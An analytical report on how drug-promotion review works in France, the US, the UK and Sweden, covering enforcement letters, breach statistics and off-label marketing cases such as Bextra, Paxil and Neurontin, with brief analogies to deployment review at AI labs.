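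The fee is trivial for a drug company, but the wait can be expensive. ANSM accepts applications only during fixed windows, and has two months from the end of each window to decide. Companies can start filling in the form for advertising to professionals early, but the form, *Demande de visa PM*, says that anything sent before the window opens is inadmissible. If the Drug A brochure is ready on 1 February 2027, it has missed the window that closed on 29 January and must wait for the next one, which opens on 8 April. ANSM then has until 24 June to answer, nearly five months after the brochure was ready. For a new drug, the company can save some time by applying before the drug has final authorisation, although it can't use the advertisement until the drug is authorised.

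If ANSM hasn't decided by the deadline, the application counts as accepted. This protects companies from a slow agency, but it also lets an advertisement reach doctors with a valid visa that the regulator never decided to grant. An overloaded agency would presumably let more advertisements through this way. A visa usually records a dated decision by an outside body, which neither a committee nor a signatory can provide, but a visa granted by default shows only that the deadline passed without a decision.

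A visa doesn't relieve the company of all responsibility either. A company that applied before the drug was authorised has to check the advertisement against the final authorisation. Advertising must stop while ANSM is reassessing a drug's benefits and risks. In an emergency, the agency can also suspend a visa for advertising to the public, and it can withdraw one if it gives reasons, according to French Business Law's *Article L5122-8*, an English translation of the statute. Prior approval may make it awkward for an agency to act against a misleading advertisement, since it would have to admit that it had cleared it.

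US drug companies rarely need the FDA's consent before using promotional material. This is usually true even when they must submit it early, as with accelerated approvals. If a company asks the FDA for advice, the company's own committee or executive still decides whether to use the material.

Asking the FDA for advice can also delay a company's use of a claim. The FDA aims to review a package of launch materials within 45 days, and RAPS's *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products* describes what the package can include. A consumer advertisement can't exceed four pages, for instance, and a patient brochure can't exceed twelve. Slide kits and journal reprints have lower priority and no target review time. While it waits, the company should not use the claims it has asked about, or similar ones. If it asked about "by a third", it would have to keep that claim out of its brochures, website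 and sales presentations until the FDA replied. A company therefore has a reason not to ask if it is confident of its headline or worried about the answer.

The FDA's advice leaves a useful record. After the agency's earlier comments on Lytgobi, for example, Taiho Oncology could hardly argue that the FDA's 2025 objection raised a new problem.

### Evidence on which arrangement works best

The available evidence doesn't settle which of these arrangements lets through the fewest misleading pieces. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) compared the UK with Sweden, where the industry also polices its own promotion. The study found frequent breaches in both countries and suggested checking promotion before release as a possible reform. But it didn't compare signatories with US committees or French visas, so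 it can't show whether advance checks would have prevented the breaches.

Counting the failures of one system isn't much more informative. PMCPA's *Clause 8 Certification and Examination* lists about two dozen recent cases with a breach of the main certification rule, but without the number of pieces companies certified, we can't calculate a failure rate. Comparing such counts between countries would be worse, because they depend on how hard each country looks for violations.

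France may offer a better test. Until 2012 its agency checked advertising to health professionals after publication, and then it began approving it beforehand. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Du nouveau sur la publicité des médicaments*, Dominique Maraninchi, the head of the agency that had just gained this power, predicted that advertisements would comply fully by the time they appeared. Reviewers who don't know the dates could test his prediction by judging French advertisements from the years before and after the change against the same rules.

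## Violations found in material already in use

Old advertisements from France are easy to find because libraries keep the journals that printed them. Rejected drafts are much harder to study, because they stay in a company's review system and the company has little reason to publish them. Outsiders therefore see the misleading pieces that a committee approved, but almost never the ones it rejected.

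This makes good and bad committees hard to tell apart. Suppose one company's marketers submit 100 misleading drafts in a year and its reviewers stop 95, while a second company's more careful marketers submit ten and its reviewers stop five. Each company puts out five misleading pieces, so a regulator who found them all would see identical records, even though the first committee caught 95% of the problems and the second caught half.

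Most counts of violations also come without the total number of pieces checked. Five breaches would be alarming among 50 pieces but unremarkable among 5,000.

### Breaches in the UK and Sweden

*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) covers complaints and rulings from 2004 to 2012 from the PMCPA in the UK and its Swedish counterparts, the Information Examiner (a physician) and a committee that hears appeals. The study excludes rulings that companies overturned on appeal.

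PMCPA found a breach in 597 cases and the Swedish bodies in 536, more than one a week in each country. Most violations involved misleading promotion. In the UK, a little over half of the 1,950 separate breaches fell under the clause on information, claims and comparisons. In all, 100 of the UK cases and 101 of the Swedish ones counted as particularly serious, based on the sanctions the industry bodies had imposed.

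The totals are similar, but the complaints behind them came from very different places:

| Source of complaint | UK (933 complaints) | Sweden (916 complaints) |
|---|---|---|
| Other drug companies | 26% | 28% |
| Health professionals | 40% | 7.4% |
| Other individuals | 21% | 3.7% |
| The national medicines regulator | 0.8% | 11% |
| The industry body's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |

Swedish companies had to send the examiner copies of their print material, mailings, internet advertisements and films, whereas UK companies had to send material only if PMCPA asked for it. The Swedish examiner opened 430 cases after checking material, while PMCPA's director opened two in nine years. Without the Swedish examiner's monitoring, Sweden would have recorded 486 complaints instead of 916, and people might have concluded that its drug companies behaved much better than British ones.

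Monitoring led to 44% of Sweden's serious cases, so it didn't only find trivial breaches. None of the serious UK cases came from monitoring, and PMCPA would probably have found more of them if it had monitored for them.

The number of copies that Swedish companies submitted also makes it possible to estimate a breach rate. Submissions fell by 41%, from 4,693 in 2004 to 2,715 in 2012, while rulings of breach fell by only 23%, so breaches per submitted piece rose by about 30%. On average there were one or two breaches for every 100 pieces submitted. This rate is rough because some of the breaches involved hospitality and other conduct that companies don't submit for checking.

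The true number of violations was almost certainly higher in both countries. A company that objects to a competitor's advertisement must first try to settle directly with the competitor, and if they settle, there is no public case. Minor complaints can also end without a case report if the accused company promises to fix the problem.

Seven companies each had more than ten serious breaches across the two countries, and Pfizer had the most, with 19. All seven were among the world's 17 largest drug companies by sales, so they probably produced far more material than most. Without knowing how much, we can't say whether their reviewers were worse than other companies'.

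Repeated violations are better evidence of a failure inside the company. After a UK ruling, a company undertakes to stop using the offending claim, and companies broke these undertakings in 33 cases. In Sweden, Bayer marketed the erectile dysfunction drug Levitra as fast-acting despite three successive rulings against such claims. Its reviewers could have stopped the next piece by comparing it with a ruling the company already had, without interpreting any trial data.

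Industry-wide charges on companies in the UK averaged €765,000 a year in 2009–2012, or about 0.0051% of sales. In Sweden they averaged €447,000, or about 0.014%. Sums this small can't have given executives much financial reason to side with a cautious reviewer.

All these figures are more than a decade old. Serious breaches had been falling towards the end of the period, but in 2013 they rose from eight to 15 in the UK and from one to nine in Sweden, so the improvement may not have lasted.

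### Antidepressant advertisements in a Swedish journal

In an earlier study, *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*, Zetterqvist and Mulinari (2013) collected every antidepressant advertisement printed in the country's main medical journal from 1994 to 2003, so violations could be measured as a share of all the advertisements. They found 124 different advertisements for 13 products, printed 722 times in total. They then matched the advertisements to the rulings of the Swedish industry bodies.

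Of the 722 printed advertisements, 247 (34%) broke the industry's code. This is far higher than the one or two breaches per 100 pieces in the later Swedish figures, partly because the two studies count different things. The 247 came from only 23 cases, an average of about eleven printings per case. We should count every printing to measure how often doctors saw a misleading advertisement, but count each advertisement only once, however many times the journal ran it, to measure how often reviewers made a mistake.

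Rulings against wrongful claims came an average of 15 weeks after the claims were first printed, and in a quarter of cases 47 weeks or more. By then, an advertisement could have had most of its effect. Companies paid about €108,000 in fines over the ten years, roughly 0.009% of their antidepressant sales.

The 34% figure shouldn't be applied to drug promotion in general. Zetterqvist and Mulinari chose a period in which companies were advertising new antidepressants intensively, and advertisements for other drugs may have broken the rules much less often. But the figure may be too low for antidepressants, because it includes only advertisements that the industry bodies had ruled against, and Zetterqvist and Mulinari think those bodies missed many violations.

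The paper's main example is the response rate, the share of patients whose depression score fell by more than half. In the studies that companies had submitted to the Swedish regulator, an average of 48% of patients responded to the drug and 32% to placebo. The highest response rate in any drug group was 67.9%. The paper therefore treated any claim of 70% or more as misleading, and found that the industry bodies repeatedly let inflated response rates pass.

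A company's own reviewers could easily make the same mistake. If an advertisement cited one published trial with a 70% response rate, a medical reviewer who checked the claim against that trial would find that it matched. To see the problem, the reviewer would need to know that most other trials had found much weaker results.

### FDA letters before and after September 2025

Law firms track the FDA's letters on drug promotion. Hall Render's *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025) covers the years when the agency sent few letters, and King & Spalding's *Prescription Drugs and Biologics 2025 FDA Advertising & Promotion Enforcement Letters* lists each 2025 letter with the alleged violations. Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2025) is part of a series giving quarterly totals.

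| Period | Untitled and warning letters | Count from |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | Hall Render |
| 2024 | 5 | Hall Render |
| January–June 2025 | 5 | King & Spalding |
| July–September 2025 | More than 100 | Covington & Burling |
| October–December 2025 | 4 | Covington & Burling |
| January–March 2026 | 10 | Covington & Burling |
| April–June 2026 | 10 | Covington & Burling |

Nearly all the letters in the 2025 surge went out in September. The FDA's list has 52 untitled letters dated September 9, covering about 40 products. AstraZeneca received three letters that day about television advertisements for the asthma drug Fasenra, and Boehringer Ingelheim received three about the diabetes drug Jardiance. Manatt's *FDA Releases Enforcement Letters Related to DTC Advertising* notes that some letters that month went to telehealth companies and compounding pharmacies, so those letters had nothing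 to do with drug companies' review committees.

Two more untitled letters in July 2026 brought that year's total to 21, according to Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*. There was also one warning letter. RAPS has since reported the letter to Arcutis over the *Good Morning America* segment and, in *FDA issues untitled letter to Alar for false advertising of investigational drug*, another about an experimental ketamine treatment for depression. The 2026 total is therefore probably at least 23 untitled letters, far below the peak of September 2025 but several times the usual annual number before then.

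The surge could have happened without review committees getting worse. The number of letters depends on how many pieces companies put out, what share of them are misleading, how many the FDA examines, and how often it decides to write. Say companies put out 100,000 pieces in a year and 2% are misleading. If the FDA examines 1% of the pieces and writes about half of the misleading ones it finds, it will send ten letters. If it examines 10%, it will send 100, even though the committees have done the same job.

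Several facts suggest that this is mostly what happened. King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) attributes the surge chiefly to the crackdown on drug advertising that the FDA announced on September 9. The FDA's centre for biological products, which oversees vaccines, also sent a letter that month about the nasal flu vaccine FluMist. According to Covington & Burling, it was the first letter the centre's promotion staff had posted since 2018. Vaccine promotion is unlikely to have been free of violations for seven years and then to have developed them in the same week as other promotion.

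In one of the July 2026 letters, the FDA objected to a video for the TOBI Podhaler, an inhaled antibiotic for people with cystic fibrosis. Levy and Koblitz point out that the video's identification number suggests the company had been using it since 2022. If so, the reviewers had approved the video about four years before the FDA cited it as a violation.

More promotion would also produce more violations, even with equally good reviewers. But the industry benchmark quoted earlier put the growth in material at 29% in a year, far too little to explain a jump from five letters in six months to more than 100 in three. The letters can't rule out a decline in the quality of review as well, and the fall to four letters in the last quarter of 2025 doesn't show that quality recovered.

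Years with few letters are just as hard to interpret. The FDA's old estimate was about 104,000 promotional pieces a year, so the five letters in 2024 amount to roughly one for every 20,000 pieces. That ratio doesn't show that committees got the rest right. In early 2025 the FDA's promotion office was also working after layoffs, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *OPDP Is Still Standing*. The layoffs probably left fewer people to read the material.

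### The Beyfortus emails

Beyfortus is an antibody injected into babies to protect them from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The virus often causes just a cold, but in infants it can spread to the lungs. The FDA approved Beyfortus only to prevent RSV "lower respiratory tract disease", meaning illness in the lungs and lower airways.

On July 15, 2026, the FDA sent Sanofi an untitled letter about two emails to health professionals. In the headline of one email, prepared that January, Sanofi urged readers to "help prevent RSV disease in infants with Beyfortus" and mentioned the benefit to public health. The FDA quoted the headline and three other sentences that used the phrase "RSV disease" without mentioning the lower airways. It reasoned that the phrase covers colds as well as lung infections, and that the emails therefore suggested Beyfortus prevents RSV illness in general.

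The email did state the full approved indication correctly, under its own heading, after four short paragraphs and before the safety information and the button for ordering more stock. It also referred twice to protecting infants from "RSV-LRTI", an abbreviation for RSV lower respiratory tract infection that it spelled out near the end. The FDA acknowledged both but found that they did not correct the overall impression. It concluded that the emails misbranded the drug and asked Sanofi to list any other materials with similar claims and explain how it would stop using them.

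Levy and Koblitz think this was a poor use of the FDA's time. They call the July letters "filler" to meet whatever internal quota the agency may have. They argue that the FDA is reading claims very literally and dismissing their context, and that health professionals are unlikely to prescribe or give a drug because of one email. They also suggest that sending so many letters may have weakened each one's effect.

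They are probably right that the emails did little harm. A doctor who took the headline literally would still give Beyfortus to the same babies, but might expect it to prevent more colds than it does. The FDA's letter includes no evidence about how doctors read the emails. It also arrived well after the relevant season, since the email includes a question about whether the clinic has enough stock to last until March 31.

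However, the headline's wording was broader than the approved use, and a regulatory reviewer could have seen that by comparing the headline with the approved labelling. Adding "lower respiratory tract" would have fixed it. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(My FDA, Just Wrote Me) A Letter* supports this view and treats a misleading impression of the approved use as one of the core risks for companies. The reviewers should have raised the point, even if they then had a respectable argument for leaving the headline unchanged.

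The reviewers may well have noticed the difference. Someone at Sanofi could have pointed it out and then agreed that the full indication further down was enough. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the reviewers missed the problem or saw it and accepted the risk. Better training might help reviewers who missed it, but wouldn't help those who noticed it and lost the argument.

### What a committee should have caught

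Covington & Burling summarise the FDA's reasoning in each of the ten untitled letters posted from April to June 2026. Most of the letters allege several violations, so the numbers below add up to more than ten.

| Alleged violation | Letters | What a reviewer would need to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A serious risk is missing or incomplete | 5 | The approved labelling |
| The piece suggests a broader use than the approved one | 4 | The approved labelling, and a view on how much small print can correct |
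| A factual statement is false or has no support | 3 | The labelling, the cited reference or a list of competing drugs |
| A television or video advertisement doesn't give the main risks in speech and text together | 2 | The FDA's rule and the finished video |
| The company didn't file Form 2253 | 1 | The filing record |
| Layout, timing or pictures play down the risks | 6 | Judgement about the finished piece |
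| The evidence doesn't establish the claimed benefit | 5 | Judgement about the design of the trials |

Seven of the ten letters contain at least one allegation that a reviewer could have checked against the approved labelling, a reference or a written rule. Pfizer's Facebook videos for the lymphoma drug Adcetris, for example, didn't mention that patients must not take it with bleomycin, another cancer drug, because the combination can damage the lungs. A website for Lucemyra claimed that no other FDA-approved non-opioid drug was proven to ease opioid withdrawal, although the FDA had approved other versions of the same drug.

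A video for Photofrin, a light-activated cancer treatment, had a more dangerous error. The voiceover told health professionals that they "may" clear dead tissue from the airway afterwards if some tumour remains. The approved labelling requires them to do this after every treatment, because the debris can block the patient's breathing. Pinnacle Biologics had already received two letters about Photofrin in September 2025, which should have prompted it to recheck everything it was using to promote the drug.

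The older European cases include similar failures. Takeda claimed in UK advertising for the diabetes drug Actos that there were "no long-term cardio-vascular concerns", but did not mention that the drug could cause or worsen heart failure. A reviewer checking the product information should have rejected the advertisement immediately.

Reviewers may never have seen some of this material. The 2025 warning letter to Sprout about Addyi, for instance, concerned an Instagram post by the company's chief executive, for which Sprout had not filed a Form 2253.

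**Net impression** is harder to judge. A television advertisement for the leukaemia drug Brukinsa showed an older woman, worried about her treatment, preparing to cross a narrow bridge and later smiling from a mountaintop, with the line "See your future clearly again". The FDA thought this implied that the drug improves patients' emotional and physical quality of life, which the company's trials had not established. A reviewer could have exposed the problem by asking what evidence the company had that patients feel better.

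The FDA now seems to act on this kind of violation more readily. In four of the five letters that King & Spalding lists for the first half of 2025, the agency alleged that some or all of the risk information was missing. In a September letter about a television advertisement for the bowel drug Linzess, it alleged only that scene changes and striking visuals distracted viewers from the spoken risks. A committee that approved the Linzess advertisement a year earlier could reasonably have thought it was safe to run, since the agency had sent so few letters of any kind.

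In seven of the ten letters from the second quarter of 2026, the FDA acknowledged that the piece included a definition, a footnote or the full indication, but decided that this didn't correct the misleading impression. Footnotes are a natural compromise for a committee that works by consensus, because marketing keeps its headline and the doctor on the committee gets a qualification underneath. If committees often settle arguments this way, they will keep approving material that the FDA considers misleading, even when reviewers have spotted the problem.

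Lundbeck's website for the migraine drug Vyepti is probably an example. Lundbeck claimed there that 40% of patients on the higher dose were completely free of migraine for a month or more, compared with 22% on placebo. The FDA objected that this was a post hoc analysis, meaning the researchers had not planned it before the trial. If researchers look at trial results in enough ways, they will eventually find an impressive difference by chance. Lundbeck had labelled the analysis as post hoc in a footnote, so somebody there knew what it was and must have thought the label was enough.

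**Disputes over trial evidence** are the hardest to blame on reviewers. The website for Amvuttra, a heart drug, said patients had a 36% lower risk of death over three and a half years. The trial compared the drug with a placebo for the first three years, but everyone still taking part received the drug in the final six months, leaving no control group. The FDA said results from those months could reflect the natural course of the disease or differences in which patients chose to continue. The company could reply that giving the drug to the placebo group should have narrowed the gap between the groups. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't answer the concern about who chose to continue.

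The approved labelling doesn't always settle these disputes. Incyte described responses to Niktimvo, a drug for a complication of transplants, as "fast and lasting". The FDA objected that the median response lasted only 1.9 months before the disease progressed, the patient died or a new treatment began. It acknowledged that, in the approved labelling, 60% of the patients who responded kept their response for at least twelve months, but argued that this figure left out patients whose disease had progressed. Two careful reviewers could read the same labelling and disagree about whether the responses were "lasting". AI labs have no approved text, so they should expect more of these disagreements.

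Other disputes are about how literally to read everyday language. In the TOBI Podhaler video, a voiceover suggested that patients could use the inhaler "in the car" or "anywhere". The FDA objected because the approved instructions have several steps that need good lighting and stable conditions. Sheppard Mullin's *What to Watch* (2026) describes letters from early 2026 in which the FDA also objected to oversimplified instructions, and to taglines that didn't match the trial results. It adds that companies might be able to challenge some of the FDA's interpretations.

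Companies can write back to the FDA to defend their material, but they rarely seem to do so in public. The FDA's list of untitled letters from 2017 to November 2025 included a company's response to only one letter, about the migraine drug Emgality. A committee that wants to learn from other companies' letters can therefore usually read only the FDA's side of the argument.

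## Violations that never reach the committee

A review committee can only reject what someone sends it. Suppose Drug A's new brochure uses the text its committee agreed on for the advertisement. A sales representative hands it to a doctor and mentions that several of the doctor's colleagues also give Drug A to patients with high blood pressure who have never had a heart attack. The representative has promoted the drug off-label, but the company's review system contains only the lawful brochure.

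Much of the conduct behind the largest US settlements over drug marketing never reached a review committee. Such conduct rarely appears in the FDA's untitled letters, which mostly concern material the agency can read or watch.

### Ways around an approved brochure

The simplest of these violations happens in conversation. Companies aren't supposed to discuss unapproved uses unless a doctor asks, but a representative can steer a doctor into asking. "Do you see much high blood pressure here?" might be enough. Nobody normally records these visits, and *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin* notes that researchers had published little on what happens in them. Most of the evidence they had came from what doctors remembered long afterwards.

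When a doctor asks about an unapproved use, the company's medical information department can lawfully reply with a letter about it. The letter may be accurate, and reviewers may have approved its wording. But if a sales representative invented or prompted the question, the letter is disguised promotion. A reviewer can't tell this from the text. They would have to look at the requests and notice, for example, that forty doctors in one representative's territory had asked the same question in a week.

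Companies also pay doctors to give talks to other doctors, often over dinner. The committee can approve the slides, but the speaker may bring different ones, or stick to the approved slides and then recommend an unapproved use of the drug when someone in the audience asks.

Sponsored education is harder to deal with. Drug companies help pay for many continuing medical education courses, which doctors take to keep their knowledge up to date. The committee has no reason to review an independent course, because its content isn't the company's promotion, but a company can still fund courses whose speakers are known to favour an unapproved use. Staff of the US Senate Finance Committee found that drug companies had used educational grants to enlarge the market for their products, and the staff were most concerned about grants that encouraged unapproved uses. Sending the course to the company's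 reviewers wouldn't be a good solution, because the course would be less independent if the company edited the lectures.

### What whistleblowers described

The best overview of these methods is *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011), which analysed whistleblower complaints, mostly from people who worked in the companies. The complaints were filed under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue over false claims for government money. The study included only drug marketing cases that the Justice Department had joined, which left 41 complaints in 18 cases from January 1996 to October 2010. Of the 55 whistleblowers, 39 were sales representatives, 11 were managers and five were doctors from outside the company. Sixteen of the cases had settled, for a total of $7.9 billion.

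All 41 complaints alleged off-label promotion to prescribers. The table lists the most relevant practices, with a judgement of how much of each a typical review committee would have seen.

| Alleged practice | Complaints (of 41) | What a committee would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, gifts or other financial incentives for doctors | 35 | Little or nothing |
| One-sided or false accounts of the evidence | 31 | Approved slides and article reprints, but not what anyone said about them |
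| Influence over continuing medical education | 22 | Nothing, if the company classed the course as independent |
| Influence over journal articles, including ghostwriting | 20 | The published article, as a reference for a claim |
| Internal documents and brochures about off-label marketing | 17 | Only what staff chose to submit |

In 35 complaints, the company allegedly promoted a drug for a disease other than the approved one. In most cases, whistleblowers described private conversations with prescribers as a leading method of promotion. One reason may be that a regulatory reviewer would spot the unapproved use in a brochure within minutes. Kesselheim and colleagues doubt that anyone except an insider or a doctor could have exposed many of the practices.

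Twenty-five complaints also described concealment. In 16, company lawyers warned staff against off-label marketing, but staff generally understood the warnings as a way to give the company "plausible deniability". Twelve described direct orders to conceal, such as removing every mention of off-label marketing from internal reports. One whistleblower said that a company had labeled material about unapproved uses "do not detail", meaning that representatives shouldn't present it to doctors, but had designed the labels to come off easily. The labels might have reassured a reviewer who saw the material.

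These are allegations, and no judge or jury tested them at a full trial. The sample is also biased because most of the complaints came from sales representatives, who know more about sales visits than about committee meetings. Several complaints about the same company may have inflated some counts. The study is therefore good evidence of how companies could get around review, but it doesn't show how often they did so or what their committees decided.

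Complaints in the UK, by contrast, came mostly from outside the company. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* examined 74 PMCPA rulings on off-label promotion from 2003 to 2012. Rival companies started 42 of the cases, health professionals 16, and company employees and representatives only three. A rival can easily get a brochure but can't sit in on a private sales visit, so the UK rulings probably understate how much off-label promotion was spoken. American insiders also had a financial reason to come forward, since whistleblowers can receive a share of what the government recovers.

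### Bextra

In November 2001 the FDA approved the painkiller Bextra for arthritis and menstrual pain. Its maker had also applied to sell it for acute pain, including pain after surgery. The FDA refused because a study had found an excess of cardiovascular problems among heart bypass patients who took it.

Pfizer's salespeople promoted Bextra for surgical pain anyway. In 2009 the company's subsidiary Pharmacia & Upjohn agreed to plead guilty to misbranding Bextra with intent to defraud or mislead, a felony, and to pay $1.3 billion, according to the Justice Department. Pfizer paid another $1 billion to settle civil allegations about Bextra and other drugs, including allegations of kickbacks to doctors. It denied all the civil allegations, including the kickbacks, except for "certain improper actions" in promoting the antibiotic Zyvox.

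Mary Holloway, a manager who supervised about 100 sales staff, pleaded guilty to distributing a misbranded drug, a misdemeanour. The FDA's *Proposal to Debar*, a letter proposing to ban her from working for drug companies for five years, sets out the facts behind her conviction. In December 2001 she received the FDA's letter about Bextra's safety, forwarded it to other managers and asked them not to show it to the sales representatives. In April 2002 she emailed her staff telling them to promote Bextra to surgeons as a way to reduce the risk of blood clots, although she knew of no study showing that it did. Her staff also told doctors that the drug had no cardiovascular risks.

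Her team's most effective way around review may have been to write documents for doctors to use as their own. The sales staff drafted and distributed "standing orders" and treatment protocols, which are written instructions on what to give patients in situations such as after surgery. These called for Bextra at unapproved doses and for unapproved uses. Once a hospital adopts a protocol, its nurses follow it as hospital policy, and it doesn't look like drug advertising.

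Neither the FDA's letter nor the Justice Department's announcement mentions a review committee, so neither shows whether Pfizer's reviewers saw the protocols or the email. Probably nobody asked them, since a regulatory reviewer is unlikely to have approved written instructions to use a drug for surgical pain weeks or months after the FDA had refused to allow it. A committee that reviews sales training material would have good reason to see Holloway's email, but a manager can email the whole team in seconds without telling the committee.

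Staff also allegedly misused two kinds of material that reviewers may well have approved. CBS News' *Pfizer's West Side Story* describes a whistleblower's claim that representatives gave doctors reprints of journal articles on unapproved uses, and were told to fold the first page to the back beforehand. That page stated what Bextra was and wasn't approved for. A reviewer who approved the reprint would have seen every word the doctor received, but in a different order. CBS News' *Document Shows Rogue Bextra Operation Inside Pfizer* reports prosecutors' allegation that Holloway had staff send medical letters to doctors loyal to a rival drug, Vioxx, as if those doctors had asked Pfizer a question.

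Holloway's lawyer denied that hers was a rogue sales team. According to CBS News' *Pfizer Exec*, the lawyer told the court that sales regions across the company were collecting and sharing protocols, that two of Holloway's superiors had complimented her on a presentation, and that a Pfizer medical director at the meeting had called her "awesome". The lawyer was seeking a lighter sentence, so this isn't neutral evidence. Holloway received a $75,000 fine and two years' probation, Fierce Biotech's *Pharmaceutical Company Manager Sentenced for Off-Label Marketing* reports. But the subsidiary's guilty plea makes a purely local operation less plausible. If a medical director did hear the message and like it, then some of Pfizer's doctors knew about it even though nobody had asked them to review it.

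Bextra's official advertising had problems too. In 2005 the FDA objected that promotional materials for Bextra and a related drug, Celebrex, omitted or played down risks. The Alaska Department of Law alleged that Pfizer also used words and images in advertisements to hint at unapproved uses. Reviewers would normally see advertisements, so if the state was right, part of the problem was poor review.

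After the settlement, Pfizer had to set written standards for handling questions about unapproved uses and to monitor its representatives' dealings with doctors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Representing the Drug or Medical Device Manufacturer in an Investigation* (2019). The government evidently didn't think better review of brochures would be enough.

### Wellbutrin and Paxil

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) pleaded guilty in July 2012 to misbranding two antidepressants, Paxil and Wellbutrin, and to failing to report safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia. It paid $1 billion for those crimes and $2 billion to settle civil claims. The Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* describes everything outside the three criminal counts as "allegations only". New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that GSK said the civil settlement was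 not an admission of wrongdoing over drugs such as Lamictal and Advair.

In the plea itself, however, GSK admitted "expressly and unequivocally" that it committed the crimes charged, according to the law firm Hunton. That admission covers the offences but not necessarily every detail of how GSK committed them. Much of that detail comes from the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012), which sets out what prosecutors believed they could have proved at trial.

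Prosecutors said that GSK promoted Wellbutrin for weight loss, sexual dysfunction, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from 1999 to 2003, when the FDA had approved it only for major depression. GSK allegedly used paid speakers, supposedly independent education and "sham advisory boards", where doctors were nominally paid for advice but heard promotion. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, the government claimed that one speaker, a doctor, received $2 million from 2001 to 2003 and often made off-label claims. The doctor replied that the complaint took his talks out of context and that he never meant them to sell drugs.

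The Wellbutrin case is also the only one of the three with some evidence about approved material. In 2011 James Millar, a GSK marketing executive, testified about the company's two top speakers on the drug, both doctors, whose slides had included information on unapproved uses. Millar said he went to monitor one of them and got him to switch to a "company approved" slide kit, according to *Wellbutrin* (Fiddaman, 2011), a blog post by a GSK critic that relays a legal news report. GSK therefore seems to have had slides it considered acceptable, while one of its highest-paid speakers used his own.

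Millar testified at the trial of Lauren Stevens, a GSK lawyer accused of obstructing an FDA inquiry into Wellbutrin. The judge acquitted Stevens of all charges. Her indictment, posted online by the campaign group PsychRights, quotes letters she sent to speakers who had given her their slides. She told them that GSK had reviewed the slides and found unapproved uses in them, which violated FDA requirements, company policy and the speakers' contracts.

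Neither source reports whether a committee had seen those slides before the speakers used them. But once a company lawyer looked at them, she easily found the fault. A rule that speakers could use only approved slides would have helped if someone had attended the talks to check. Even then, a speaker could have said anything in reply to questions.

The Paxil case centered on a journal article. The FDA had never approved the drug for anyone under 18. Prosecutors said GSK helped prepare, publish and distribute an article reporting that Paxil had worked in a trial of young people with depression, when the trial had failed to show this. GSK allegedly held back data from two other studies in which the drug also failed. It also sponsored dinners, lunches and spa events at which a paid speaker promoted Paxil for children and adolescents.

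A committee that received a brochure about treating depressed teenagers with Paxil should have rejected it based on the labelling alone, because the drug was not approved for that use. A salesperson could use the article for the same purpose without it looking like promotion, and it would have misled any reviewer who trusted it. The Justice Department's account does not describe any decision by GSK's committee about the article.

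### Neurontin

Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty in 2004 to illegally marketing Neurontin, as part of a $430 million settlement. The drug was originally approved as an add-on treatment for some kinds of epilepsy, but doctors widely prescribed it for pain and psychiatric conditions. A former medical liaison at the company started the case with a whistleblower complaint in 1996.

Documents from the litigation show how the company's Parke-Davis division built a literature on unapproved uses. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that Parke-Davis hired two medical communication companies to produce a series of articles. They planned the topics and paid doctors to work with ghostwriters on manuscripts for medical journals. An earlier study of the documents linked seven published articles to this sponsorship, of which four were favourable to the drug and three were neutral.

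Seven articles are too few to prove much from their conclusions alone, and a company-funded article can be accurate. But the company had a commercial reason to choose topics on which it expected favourable findings. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, another study of the Neurontin documents, points out that no regulation requires companies to publish all their findings. Companies may also legally give doctors peer-reviewed articles about unapproved uses under certain conditions, including that the information isn't false or misleading. A company could therefore publish only its favourable results and give doctors an article in which every sentence is correct.

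These accounts of the Neurontin documents describe how articles were planned and don't record any decision by a promotional review committee. If such a committee had received one of the articles as a reprint, it could have checked the statistics and the journal's name. To find out how the article came about, the committee would have had to ask who proposed it, who wrote it and which other studies existed.

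Most of the conduct in these three cases is more than twenty years old. By 2019, according to Arnold & Porter, the government had been focusing less on off-label marketing and more on kickbacks. The later cases still involve the same channels. In 2015, Warner Chilcott pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $125 million in a case about payments to doctors through speaker programmes and medical education events. Closer review of the slides wouldn't have prevented those payments, because presenting the slides wasn't their purpose.

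### Why unsubmitted material matters so much

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a committee's success depends on what it receives. Suppose a company produces 1,000 faulty brochures, talks, letters and sales messages in a year. Three reviewers work independently, and each catches 70% of the faulty items they review. The chance that all three miss the same item is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the company submits everything, only about 27 faulty items get through.

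Now suppose staff never submit 200 of the 1,000 faulty items. The reviewers miss 2.7% of the other 800, or about 22, so about 222 faulty items (22%) reach doctors or patients. That is about eight times as many as before, even though the reviewers miss the same share of what they see.

| Arrangement | Never submitted | Submitted but missed | Total faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, everything submitted | 0 | 27 | 27 |
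| Three reviewers, 20% never submitted | 200 | 22 | 222 |
| Four reviewers, 20% never submitted | 200 | 6 | 206 |
| Three reviewers, 10% never submitted | 100 | 24 | 124 |

Hiring a fourth reviewer barely changes the total number of violations, while halving the number of unsubmitted items nearly halves it. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI lab whose staff start using a model before anyone has submitted it for deployment review.

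Nobody knows what share of faults never reaches the committee, and it surely varies a lot. The calculation also treats all faults as equally serious, but the hidden ones are probably worse on average, since people have most reason to avoid review when they expect a refusal. A stricter committee could make this worse if salespeople respond to each rejected brochure by making its claim in conversation.

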